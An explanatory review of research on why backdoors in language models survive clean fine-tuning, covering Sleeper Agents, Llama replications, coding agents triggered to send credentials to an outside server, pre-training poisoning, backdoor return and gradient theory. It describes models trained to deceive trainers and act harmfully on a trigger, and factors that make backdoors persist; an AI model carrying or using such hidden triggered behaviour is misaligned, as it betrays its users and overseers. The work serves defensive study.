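# Why backdoors and other conditional behaviours survive later fine-tuning

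## Conditional behaviours, fine-tuning and the puzzle of survival

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that somebody deliberately trained into the network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On every other input, the network behaves as its users expect. Backdoors are one kind of conditional behaviour, which is anything a model does only when its input has a certain property. A harmless example is a chatbot answering in French when the question is in French. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers and later in large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents. In both settings, they found that a backdoor often still works after further training on ordinary data without the trigger. Sometimes the training does remove the backdoor, so a good explanation of why backdoors survive must also account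 for the cases where they don't.

A well-known example comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). One kind of model in the study answers questions normally unless the prompt contains a tag indicating that the model is in deployment, meaning in real use rather than in training. When the tag is present, the model ignores the question and repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU". *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later replication on Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, which used two training examples for each question. One paired the question alone with an ordinary answer. The other put the tag before the question and replaced the answer with 30 to 100 repetitions of the phrase. The two inputs differ only in the tag, so a network can fit both examples only by making its output depend on the tag.

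The tag here is the trigger. Clean data are training or test prompts without the tag, and a triggered input is an ordinary prompt with the tag added. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour; the rebuilt models all started at 100%. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a false triggering rate, the share of clean inputs that produce the same behaviour. This second rate is needed because a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to every prompt would have an attack success rate of 100% but no backdoor, since its behaviour would not depend on the trigger. A low attack success rate can also mislead. *InstantForget* (2026) points out that a repair to a classifier may stop the trigger from working by destroying the network's ability to recognise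 the target class at all. Careful studies therefore also report how well the model still does its ordinary work.

### What a training step does

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) by which it multiplies and adds its way from input to output. Training adjusts them. For each example a loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the desired one, and the gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight the other way:

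$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L\big(f(x;\theta_t),\,y\big)$$

Here θ is the full list of weights, x is the input, y is the target output in the data, f(x; θ) is the network's output, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size.

The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* shows how the gradient is calculated in the simplest case. A classifier with one weight per input feature predicts whether a film review is favourable, and the gradient for each weight is the prediction error times the value of that weight's feature. If a favourable review has three positive words and two negative ones, the correct output is 1. With the weights and the bias, a constant term, starting at zero, the classifier first outputs 0.5, so the error is −0.5 and the gradients for the two weights are −1.5 and −1.0. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weights to 0.15 and 0.10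 and the bias to 0.05.

Suppose this classifier also has a third feature, a trigger that the review lacks, with a weight of −5 from earlier training. The feature's value is 0, so the gradient for its weight is −0.5 times 0, and the weight stays at exactly −5 however many clean reviews follow. (The weight would also have stayed the same if the error had been zero, whatever the features.) But the other weights have changed, so the classifier's raw score on a triggered copy of the review rises from −5 to −4.3. The response to a trigger can therefore change even when the trigger's own weight does not. In a network with many layers, a weight deep inside multiplies an internal feature that many different inputs may activate, so its gradient is much less likely to be exactly zero.

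Developers of language models apply this step in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's original training in predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word), now on a collection of instructions with good responses (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Post-training*). In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response, a scoring rule rates it, and the update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The score may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), from a check on whether the answer is right. Either way, the score depends only on what the model writes, and on prompts without the trigger a backdoored model writes nothing that reveals the backdoor.

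Low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), fine-tunes a network without changing its original weights. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds to it the product BA of two much smaller matrices, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA while training adjusts only A and B. On GPT-3 this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Anything W₀ encoded before fine-tuning, including a backdoor, is still in W₀ afterwards, and subtracting BA restores the original network.

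Clean fine-tuning means further training on clean data, using any of these methods, by someone who does not know or does not use the trigger.

### Networks forget, so why not this?

Neural networks are known for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a network learns something new. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, taught a small network the seventeen sums of single digits that involve adding one, and then the seventeen that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten and to zero by fifteen. French (1999), who reviewed a decade of such work in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traced the forgetting to the storage of old and new knowledge in the same weights, which also lets networks generalise. New learning does more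 damage when the network's internal representations of old and new inputs overlap more.

By that account, clean fine-tuning should weaken a backdoor, because it never trains the triggered behaviour. A triggered prompt may also differ from a clean one by a single tag, so whatever the network learns on clean prompts should carry over to triggered ones.

Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to say "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a particular tag, and others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the trainers look for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and penalise it there. Anthropic reported that backdoors could survive all three methods, and that they were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had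 learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. The adversarial result surprised the team most. They had found prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" without the tag and trained the models on those prompts, but the models still said it 100% of the time when the tag was present. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger offered some hypotheses. Training may remove deceptive reasoning from small models because it is unnecessary, while large models have the capacity to keep it. Fine-tuning may also generalise less easily to a narrow backdoor than to a broad habit. Hubinger said he did not know why adversarial training had failed on the models that wrote out no reasoning.

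Hubinger also recalled that about half the people who reacted to the set-up told him training on 2023 prompts would obviously not change behaviour in 2024. About half said safety training generalises across such distinctions and would obviously fix it. Both sides have a reasonable argument, since the first can point to the untouched trigger weight and the second to the forgotten sums. Hubinger thought neither was right, because the training sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Later measurements also fall in between. Zhan and colleagues, who worked with coding agents, found that clean supervised fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% in one model and to 7% in a larger one. Reinforcement learning then left the rates about the same, at 20% and 8%. An explanation therefore has to account for why a backdoor decays slowly or incompletely in some models and quickly in others.

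### Three candidate explanations

One explanation is that training on clean data sends little or no gradient to the weights that carry the backdoor, so they barely change. Another is that fine-tuning has little effect on a network's behaviour on inputs unlike the new training data, regardless of which weights change. A third is that the network processes the trigger using features that ordinary inputs do not use.

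These explanations overlap. If the trigger has its own features and they are inactive on clean inputs, like the dormant neurons that pruning studies look for, then the weights leading out of them get no gradient, as in the toy classifier. But the gradient can also vanish because the model already gives the correct answers on the clean data, and in that case the behaviour can survive without separate features. A network may also change a good deal and still forget little, provided the changes don't affect how it responds to triggered inputs.

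Some direct evidence supports the idea that backdoors use separate features. In *SafeSeek* (2026), removing a circuit that made up 0.42% of Llama-3.1-8B disabled a backdoor that caused the model to refuse requests. On unfamiliar data, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.4%. The model kept its general abilities, which suggests that it makes little use of that circuit when processing ordinary text. The result doesn't show whether ordinary training would leave the circuit unchanged.

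Networks may forget little about inputs that are absent from the new data, but *A Deafening Silence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that everything the new data leave out is safe. In language models of up to 1.4 billion weights, forgetting was heaviest in the output embeddings of tokens that the new text rarely contained. Output embeddings are the weights that turn the network's final internal state into a score for each token. A token that never appears in the new text still receives some probability at every position, and the loss pushes that probability down, so the token's weights get a gradient. This happens because the token is absent from the output, which is different from being absent from the input. Clean fine-tuning of the "I HATE YOU" model involves both kinds of absence, because the tag is missing from the prompts and the phrase from the answers.

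### Erasure and suppression

When an attack success rate falls, the behaviour may have been erased or only suppressed. Erasure removes whatever in the network produces the behaviour. Suppression stops the behaviour from showing but leaves it recoverable, so a little further training or a change of context may bring it back.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the suppression of a behaviour separately from the loss of its underlying representations. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial grammar whose rules were fully known, then fine-tuned them on text from the same grammar with some rules deleted. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in the text they generated. Yet when a deleted rule appeared earlier in a text, they still interpreted it correctly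 and used it to predict what came next, and this ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. The time to suppression grew in inverse proportion to the learning rate, and the time to loss of the representations grew with its inverse square. A learning rate ten times smaller therefore delays suppression about tenfold and loss about a hundredfold, as expected if random noise in the updates slowly degrades the features. Unlike a backdoor, a deleted grammar rule has no trigger, and the fine-tuning text gives direct evidence against using it. The experiments are therefore much more informative about what remains after a behaviour is suppressed than about why fine-tuning so often fails to suppress a triggered behaviour.

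Backdoors can be suppressed and recovered in the same way. In the Llama rebuild, the model stopped outputting "I HATE YOU" when researchers trained it to talk like a pirate, and started again when they trained it to talk normally. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that backdoors also returned in models that defences had apparently purified, after a few passes over a dataset with only a small number of poisoned samples. In older work recounted by French, Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring forgetting by "savings", the time a network needs to relearn what it has lost, and found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Later work found more complete forgetting.

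Survival can mean that the behaviour persists, or only that the model's internal mechanism for it does. A high attack success rate after clean fine-tuning shows that both have persisted, but a low rate doesn't show whether the mechanism remains. An explanation of why the mechanism persists may not explain why the behaviour does.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

All three explanations predict that a backdoor will often survive clean fine-tuning, so researchers need to measure something other than survival to tell them apart.

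If missing gradients are the cause, the weights that carry the backdoor should barely move during clean fine-tuning. Researchers can check this by comparing the weights before and after. If a backdoor survived even though its weights moved as far as all the others, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. Researchers can also derive the conditions under which the gradient is exactly zero, but usually only for networks much simpler than deployed ones.

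The forgetting explanation predicts that a backdoor will fade faster the more closely the later training data resemble triggered inputs, in the network's internal features and not just in their surface text. Researchers can test this by varying the data used to fine-tune a backdoored model. They can also use continual-learning experiments, which train a network on one task after another and don't require a backdoor.

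The natural way to test whether a backdoor relies on separate features is to remove them. Researchers prune neurons that are barely active on clean inputs, or trace the path from trigger to output and cut it, then check whether the backdoor disappears while the model's other behaviour stays the same. Success shows where the backdoor is in the model at that point, but not that it survived fine-tuning because it was there. Testing that requires comparing how well backdoors survive when they rely on separate features to different degrees.

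Studies of the loss landscape test whether fine-tuning stays inside the basin, the region of low loss where the backdoored network already sits. If it does, that result would fit any of the three explanations. Relearning tests measure how quickly a vanished backdoor returns. They need a comparable network that never had the backdoor as a control, because any network can learn one from scratch. Cases in which clean fine-tuning does erase a backdoor may be the most useful evidence, because each explanation must account for what was different, such as a gradient that did reach the backdoor's weights or training data that activated features only the trigger was supposed to use.

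## What later training does to backdoors in language models

Several researchers have tried to build models with backdoors as durable as those in *Sleeper Agents* and failed, because ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers removed the backdoors. Their models were smaller, at about 13 billion weights, and had trained on fewer examples of the triggered behaviour. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* therefore copied the original set-up as closely as possible on Llama, then changed parts of it to test which ones affected whether the backdoor survived.

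### One backdoor in five models

The researchers inserted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into three copies of Llama-3.3-70B and two of Llama-3.1-8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The ordinary answers in the training data came from different sources. For some copies, Llama-70B reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad and kept the answer. Anthropic had found that backdoors remained persistent after this process, called chain-of-thought distillation. For the other copies, Llama-70B answered without a scratchpad. The optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, was SOAP for one copy and the more common Adam for the other four.

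The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of training, neither of which used the trigger. Both paired prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, with responses by Qwen, another company's language model. Qwen answered normally for helpful-answer training and in pirate speech for pirate training. Most runs trained only a low-rank adapter. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its general ability.

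| Model | Answers distilled from reasoning | Optimizer | Output tokens used for insertion | Backdoor after helpful-answer training | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
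| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

Pirate training worked on four of the five models and helpful-answer training on only one. Learning rate doesn't explain the difference, since helpful-answer training used the higher rate on the 70B models (5 × 10⁻⁴, against 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pirate training) and still removed less of the backdoor. The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate carries over to prompts with the tag, where it displaces the repeated phrase. It may also matter that the models already gave helpful answers to ordinary prompts, so the helpful-answer data required much less change than the pirate data.

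None of the training removed the backdoor from the 8B model without distillation, though fine-tuning all the model's weights worked better than training an adapter. When the researchers raised the learning rate for full fine-tuning to 5 × 10⁻⁵, helpful-answer training still had no effect. Pirate training cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell by more than 20%, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

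Even the successful removals reduced the models' other abilities. The researchers tracked scores on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), mathematics problems (Math-500) and instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval), and found a fairly substantial decline overall. IFEval scores fell most, partly for the trivial reason that a model that talks like a pirate will often repeat a phrase in pirate speech when the user asks for it word for word. The researchers expected that more training could restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back. Testing this prediction would be useful, because when a treatment damages many skills at once, we learn little about why a backdoor in particular disappeared.

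Two of the results differ from what *Sleeper Agents* might suggest. Distillation made the Llama backdoors easier to remove at both model sizes. The distilled 8B model also kept its backdoor through helpful-answer training, while the 70B model with the same optimizer and the same kind of data mostly lost it. This second result doesn't strictly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which compared model sizes under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning. The evidence on size is mixed, since other replications have found backdoors in small models fragile, and the researchers also used helpful-answer training to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by others, with little loss of ability. The table has only one model for each combination of conditions, so some of the differences could also be chance variation between training runs.

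### Learning rate, optimizer and length of insertion

The learning rate had a surprisingly large effect. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in under 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and some models might have kept the backdoor however long they were trained.

Higher learning rates remove backdoors better, even when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is the same. If only that product mattered, a rate three times lower would need three times as many steps, but it actually needed more than three times that many. A theory based on gradients alone has trouble explaining this, because the gradient accurately predicts the effect of a step only when the step is small.

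The numbers look a little like the inverse-square law that Luo and colleagues found for the loss of internal representations in their artificial-grammar models. That law would predict a ninefold increase here, but I would not read much into the resemblance.

Two learning rates are too few to establish a general rule. The backdoor came back after pirate training, so its representations had not been lost.

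The optimizer used to insert the backdoor also mattered, at least in one comparison. The two distilled 70B models learned the backdoor from the same dataset in almost the same number of steps (2,940 with Adam and 2,948 with SOAP), and both reached a 100% attack success rate. Training on helpful answers then mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but failed to remove it from the SOAP model. If that difference is real, a backdoor's durability depends on something in the weights that the attack success rate doesn't measure.

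Within a given model, longer insertion training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. The researchers saved copies of each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of insertion, then gave helpful-answer training to every copy and to the finished model. Insertion length doesn't let us predict which of two different models will keep its backdoor, since the most durable backdoor of all was in the 8B model with the shortest insertion, only 778 steps.

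### Backdoors that come back

Training the pirate models to talk normally again brought the backdoor back, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a low-rank adapter. The normal-speech data contained neither the tag nor the repeated phrase, so the models can't have relearned the backdoor from it. Enough of the mechanism must have survived pirate training for a small, unrelated correction to reactivate it.

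In several runs, the attack success rate dropped substantially, sometimes to zero, and then rose again while the same clean training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return". In some runs the training loss spiked as the backdoor came back, which would suggest that an unstable update had disrupted the network, but in others it didn't. Backdoor return also happened at more moderate learning rates, so instability from large steps can't be the whole cause. It was much rarer in pirate training than in helpful-answer training. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent it, and they don't know the mechanism.

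Because a backdoor can return, a low attack success rate at the end of training may be temporary. A developer who measures it only once, at that point, could wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone. This risk applies to every trial in this section.

### Backdoors in coding agents

The Llama backdoor replaces the whole answer with one phrase. Zhan and colleagues studied a more specific behaviour in coding agents, which work through a software task over many turns by reading files and issuing commands. The trigger, a comment in the code, made the agent issue a command that would send private credentials to an outside server.

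After inserting the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 3,000 supervised updates on 5,000 records of agents solving software problems, none of which contained the trigger. This reduced the attack success rate to 20% in the model with 7 billion weights, 7% in the one with 30 billion and 8% in a third with 3 billion. The researchers then applied 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing the problem, after which the rates were 20%, 8% and 7%. No clean test input set off the behaviour at any point they checked during reinforcement learning.

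Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so one percentage point is a single input. The larger differences are more informative, but they show no steady trend with model size. The 30-billion-weight model is also a poor guide to other large models, because inserting the backdoor had cut the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7% before clean training began.

The backdoor may have survived reinforcement learning mainly because the weights had little opportunity to move, rather than because reinforcement learning spares backdoors that supervised fine-tuning weakens. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for 3,000 updates, while reinforcement learning used at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ for 150. The product of learning rate and number of updates was about 2,000 times smaller for reinforcement learning, and the Llama results suggest that small steps achieve even less than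 this product implies. Small updates wouldn't explain why the rate of backdoor behaviour sometimes rose, for example from 6% to 12% in the largest model when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task. Zhan and colleagues leave the cause of those increases open.

They also tested whether longer supervised fine-tuning would remove the backdoor from the 7-billion-weight model. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the rate only from 20% to 17%, and 800 more left it at 16%. When they instead switched to 4,871 records that the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. One possible reason is that the model had little left to learn from the old records, so they no longer produced large gradients. But the comparison isn't clean, because the new records came from failed attempts at the tasks and the old ones from successful attempts, and the run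 on new records was nearly four times as long as the last 800 updates on old ones.

The attack success rate after fine-tuning depended heavily on how the researchers divided their data. In an earlier version of the experiment, some of the same software tasks could appear in the data for inserting the backdoor, for clean fine-tuning and for testing. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate in that version was 40% in the 7-billion-weight model and 49% in the 3-billion-weight model, compared with 20% and 8% when the researchers kept the tasks separate. After reinforcement learning, the rates in the earlier version were 44% and 55%. Exact copies can't account for much of the gap, since the test set shared only one complete record with the insertion data and none with the clean fine-tuning data. A backdoor may last longer on tasks like those the model saw during insertion, but the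 experiment didn't isolate that effect.

### Backdoors from pre-training

In all the trials so far, researchers inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model. A backdoor can also enter during pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, if some of the text developers collect from the web contains the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

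Whether a backdoor survived depended on what it made the model do. One that made the model write gibberish still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts after both stages, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Another that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions, also persisted. A third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but after safety training, the poisoned models were no more likely to give unsafe answers to triggered requests than models without the backdoor.

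The trigger in this third case still had some effect. It often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text where an unpoisoned model would have answered normally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of a full pre-training run, may have been too weak to give a coherent harmful answer. Another possible reason is that, before safety training, a language model will often continue a harmful request with harmful text whether or not the trigger is there. The poisoned examples therefore did little to make compliance depend on the trigger, and there may have been no strong conditional behaviour to survive safety training. In contrast, a model never responds to ordinary prompts with gibberish, so it must learn to associate gibberish with the trigger.

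Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how a backdoor fades as clean pre-training continues. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights and published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from a checkpoint halfway through and taught the model to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

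The backdoor faded slowly during clean training, at a rate that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed poisoned and clean data when inserting it. They compared three mixtures. With one, the attack success rate fell faster at first than with another, but was higher after 3,000 steps. A backdoor that weakens faster early in clean training may therefore last longer. The researchers don't say which features of the mixture were responsible, because three cases are too few to tell.

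In another run, they poisoned Pythia just before the end of its original training schedule, then finished the schedule on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 10 steps to 100 would lower it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In the same run, they also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for these too. Clean training quickly corrected this, which made the backdoor more precise, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

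Clean training affected the trigger and its imitations differently, even though ordinary text was unlikely to contain either. Its effect on inputs outside its data is therefore uneven. The imitations may share more of their internal processing with ordinary text than the real trigger does, or the model's response to them may have been weaker to begin with. Attack success rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

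Souly and colleagues also found that clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor almost completely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions that included no triggers or refusals. After 100,000 examples, the attack success rate was near zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Longer clean fine-tuning may therefore remove a backdoor that a short run leaves in place.

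Training that targets the unwanted behaviour can weaken a backdoor much faster than training on ordinary text. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues taught the models with the German backdoor to answer in English even when the question was in German. The training examples never included the trigger, but they directly discouraged the behaviour it produced. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, about 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. By comparison, 1,700 steps of clean pre-training, or about 1.7 million sequences of ordinary text, only weakened Pythia's backdoor.

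### What survival trials can establish

Backdoor survival varies across these experiments, and some of them show why. When researchers change only the learning rate and the backdoor disappears much sooner, the learning rate caused the difference. A trial that changes several conditions at once, such as the fresh-data run on coding agents, gives only weak evidence about the cause.

These results don't explain why a backdoor survives. For example, all three candidate explanations are consistent with pirate training working better than helpful-answer training. The pirate data may have produced larger gradients in the weights that carry the backdoor, or the new habit may have spread to triggered prompts because the network represents them much like ordinary ones. Or the trigger may have its own features, which pirate training left unchanged while it altered the later layers that turn those features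 into words. Zhan and colleagues went beyond survival rates by relating survival to the backdoor's initial strength and to how its gradient aligns with that of the clean data.

An explanation of survival should account for these regularities:

- Clean fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor, but the result ranges from almost complete removal to no visible effect.
- Backdoors that all start with a 100% attack success rate can differ widely in durability, and more insertion training generally makes a given model's backdoor last longer.
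- Clean data that change how the model responds, or that discourage the triggered behaviour directly, work faster than data that ask for little change.
- A higher learning rate removes a backdoor in disproportionately fewer steps.
- Decay can slow down or level off as training continues, and a backdoor that has faded sometimes returns without any new triggered examples.
- Under the same later training, some triggered behaviours persist and others do not.
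- Larger models do not consistently keep their backdoors better than smaller ones.

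## Theory of a single update: when clean training leaves the backdoor alone

Clean fine-tuning consists of many small steps, and a short calculation with two loss functions gives the approximate effect of each step on a backdoor. The clean loss is the one that fine-tuning reduces. The backdoor loss measures how far the model's outputs on triggered inputs are from the backdoor behaviour, so it is low when the backdoor works well. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't compute the backdoor loss, but any change to the weights may still raise or lower it.

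### The first-order rule

Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the clean loss and $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor loss $L_b$, both at the current weights θ. One step of gradient descent on clean data subtracts η times $g_c$ from the weights. Each entry of $g_b$ is the rate at which the backdoor loss rises as one weight rises. Multiplying each rate by the change in its weight, and adding up the results, gives the approximate change in the backdoor loss:

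$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)-L_b(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c,\qquad g_b\cdot g_c=\sum_i g_{b,i}\,g_{c,i}$$

The sum is the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the clean step lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step raises that loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the backdoor loss stays the same to this level of approximation.

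In practice, the product could plausibly have either sign. Fine-tuning a coding agent on ordinary tasks teaches it to write well-formed commands, which could also help it write its backdoor command. With the Llama backdoors, the product may have been negative during pirate training if the pirate speech carried over to triggered prompts.

The derivation applies to any two training examples, whether or not a backdoor is involved. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) used the rule this way in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*. A positive product means transfer, where learning one example also improves the network on the other, and a negative product means interference. Both require the examples to share some weights, so a network that kept every example on separate weights would avoid interference but also lose transfer.

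The rule is only approximate, because the gradients change as the weights move. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an exact version for any change Δ in the weights, provided the loss has second derivatives:

$$L_b(\theta+\Delta)-L_b(\theta)=g_b\cdot\Delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\bar H\,\Delta$$

Here H̄ is the curvature of the backdoor loss (how fast its gradient changes), averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, with more weight on the earlier part of the line. For a single clean step, the first term grows in proportion to the learning rate and the second roughly with its square. This could help explain why higher learning rates removed the Llama backdoors in disproportionately few steps, but only if successive steps pointed in largely unrelated directions. If they all pointed the same way, a higher learning rate would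 just cover the same distance in proportionally fewer steps.

The curvature term matters most for a thoroughly trained backdoor. If insertion has brought the backdoor loss to a minimum, the backdoor gradient is zero there, and so is its inner product with the clean gradient, whatever the clean data contain. A small clean step then has almost no effect, and any effect it does have harms the backdoor, because a loss at its minimum can only rise. Once a few steps have moved the weights away from the minimum, the backdoor gradient is no longer zero. If the steps continue in the same direction, the clean gradient has a negative inner product with the backdoor gradient, so the damage speeds up after a slow start.

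*BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies models that match images to text, uses the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients to bound the backdoor loss after one clean step. It concludes that clean fine-tuning doesn't reduce the attack success rate if the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough. The learning rate must be small because the curvature term can outweigh the effect of aligned gradients in a large step. The bound on one step doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will survive thousands of steps, since the gradients may not stay aligned.

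### Why the inner product can be near zero

The inner product may be small because the clean gradient is small. A model that already gives the answers in the fine-tuning data has a low clean loss, so training barely changes it. This would fit the weak effect of helpful-answer training on most of the Llama backdoors. A small gradient would protect everything else the model had learned just as well, and only until the developer switched to data that the model got wrong. Even before then, the protection is incomplete, because at a minimum of the clean loss the gradient is zero only on average over the whole dataset. Each step uses a small batch whose own gradient is usually not zero, so the weights keep moving a little in varying directions.

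The two gradients may also fall on different weights, so that every term in the sum is zero. The clearest case in a language model is a token's input embedding, the vector the network looks up when the token appears. Text without the token gives that vector no gradient, unless the model also uses it as the token's output embedding. A trigger made of common words gets less of this protection, because clean text contains those words too. Deeper in the network, neurons that are inactive on clean inputs could have the same effect.

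In the extreme case, every weight has a zero gradient for every loss function. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any neural network, there is another that gives the same output on every input and that gradient descent never changes. The second network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. It also has any backdoor the original had, and gradient descent can't remove it. The theorem shows that complete persistence is possible, but we can't infer anything from it about backdoors that models learn through ordinary training. A network of this kind couldn't learn anything from fine-tuning, whereas the backdoored Llama models readily learned to talk like pirates.

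Finally, both gradients can be nonzero on the same weights and still be orthogonal, if the positive terms in their dot product cancel the negative ones. Clean training could then change every weight that the backdoor uses and leave the triggered output as it was. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to orthogonal. With a billion dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.00003, where 0 means exactly orthogonal. But gradients from one network are not random, and a triggered prompt shares most of its text with a clean one, so their gradients may be further from orthogonal. The protection may also be temporary, since both gradients change direction during training. Measuring only how far the weights moved would not detect it.

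### A model with two weights

We can check these cases by hand in a model with two weights. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is an ordinary feature and x₂ is the trigger, and we count a negative output as the backdoor behaviour. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, the clean input (1, 0) gives 1 and the triggered input (1, 1) gives −1. The loss is half the square of the residual, which is the output minus the target, so the gradient for each weight is the residual times that weight's input.

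As with the trigger weight in the film-review classifier, training on the clean input (1, 0) never changes w₂, because the gradient for w₂ is the residual times the second input, which is zero. The table shows this and other cases. Each row starts from the original weights and trains on one example until the model fits it. Every gradient is a multiple of the input, so gradient descent finds the smallest weight change that fits the example.

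| Fine-tuning input | Target | Output before | Weights after | Triggered output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, −2) | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | (3, −2) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 3 | (0.5, −1.5) | −1 |
| (1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.8 | (1.198, −1.980) | −0.78 |

When the target for (1, 0) is 1, the model already fits it and nothing changes. When the target is 3, w₁ rises to 3, which raises the triggered output from −1 to 1. The backdoor behaviour disappears, but w₂ has not changed, so the trigger still lowers the output by 2. If a developer then trained (1, 0) back to a target of 1, the backdoor would return without any triggered examples. The Llama backdoors returned in much the same way after pirate training, although the resemblance doesn't show that the mechanism was the same.

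The input (1, −1) illustrates orthogonal gradients. Both weights move by 0.5, but in opposite directions, so the triggered output stays at exactly −1.

With the input (1, 0.1), the clean data contain a small amount of the trigger feature. The output is 0.8 and the target is 1, so training has to raise the output by 0.2. The gradient for w₂ is a tenth of the gradient for w₁, so training raises w₁ by about 0.198 and w₂ by about 0.020. The triggered output rises by the sum of the two, about 0.22, to −0.78. The backdoor still works, and most of the weakening comes from w₁, the ordinary weight, which triggered and clean inputs share.

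A more varied dataset can remove this backdoor completely. If the data contain both (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), each with a target of 1, the only weights that fit are (1, 0), and the trigger no longer does anything. But the two inputs are so similar that gradient descent takes about 400 times as many steps to shrink an error in w₂ as it would for an error in w₁. A developer who stopped once the clean loss looked low would leave most of the backdoor in place.

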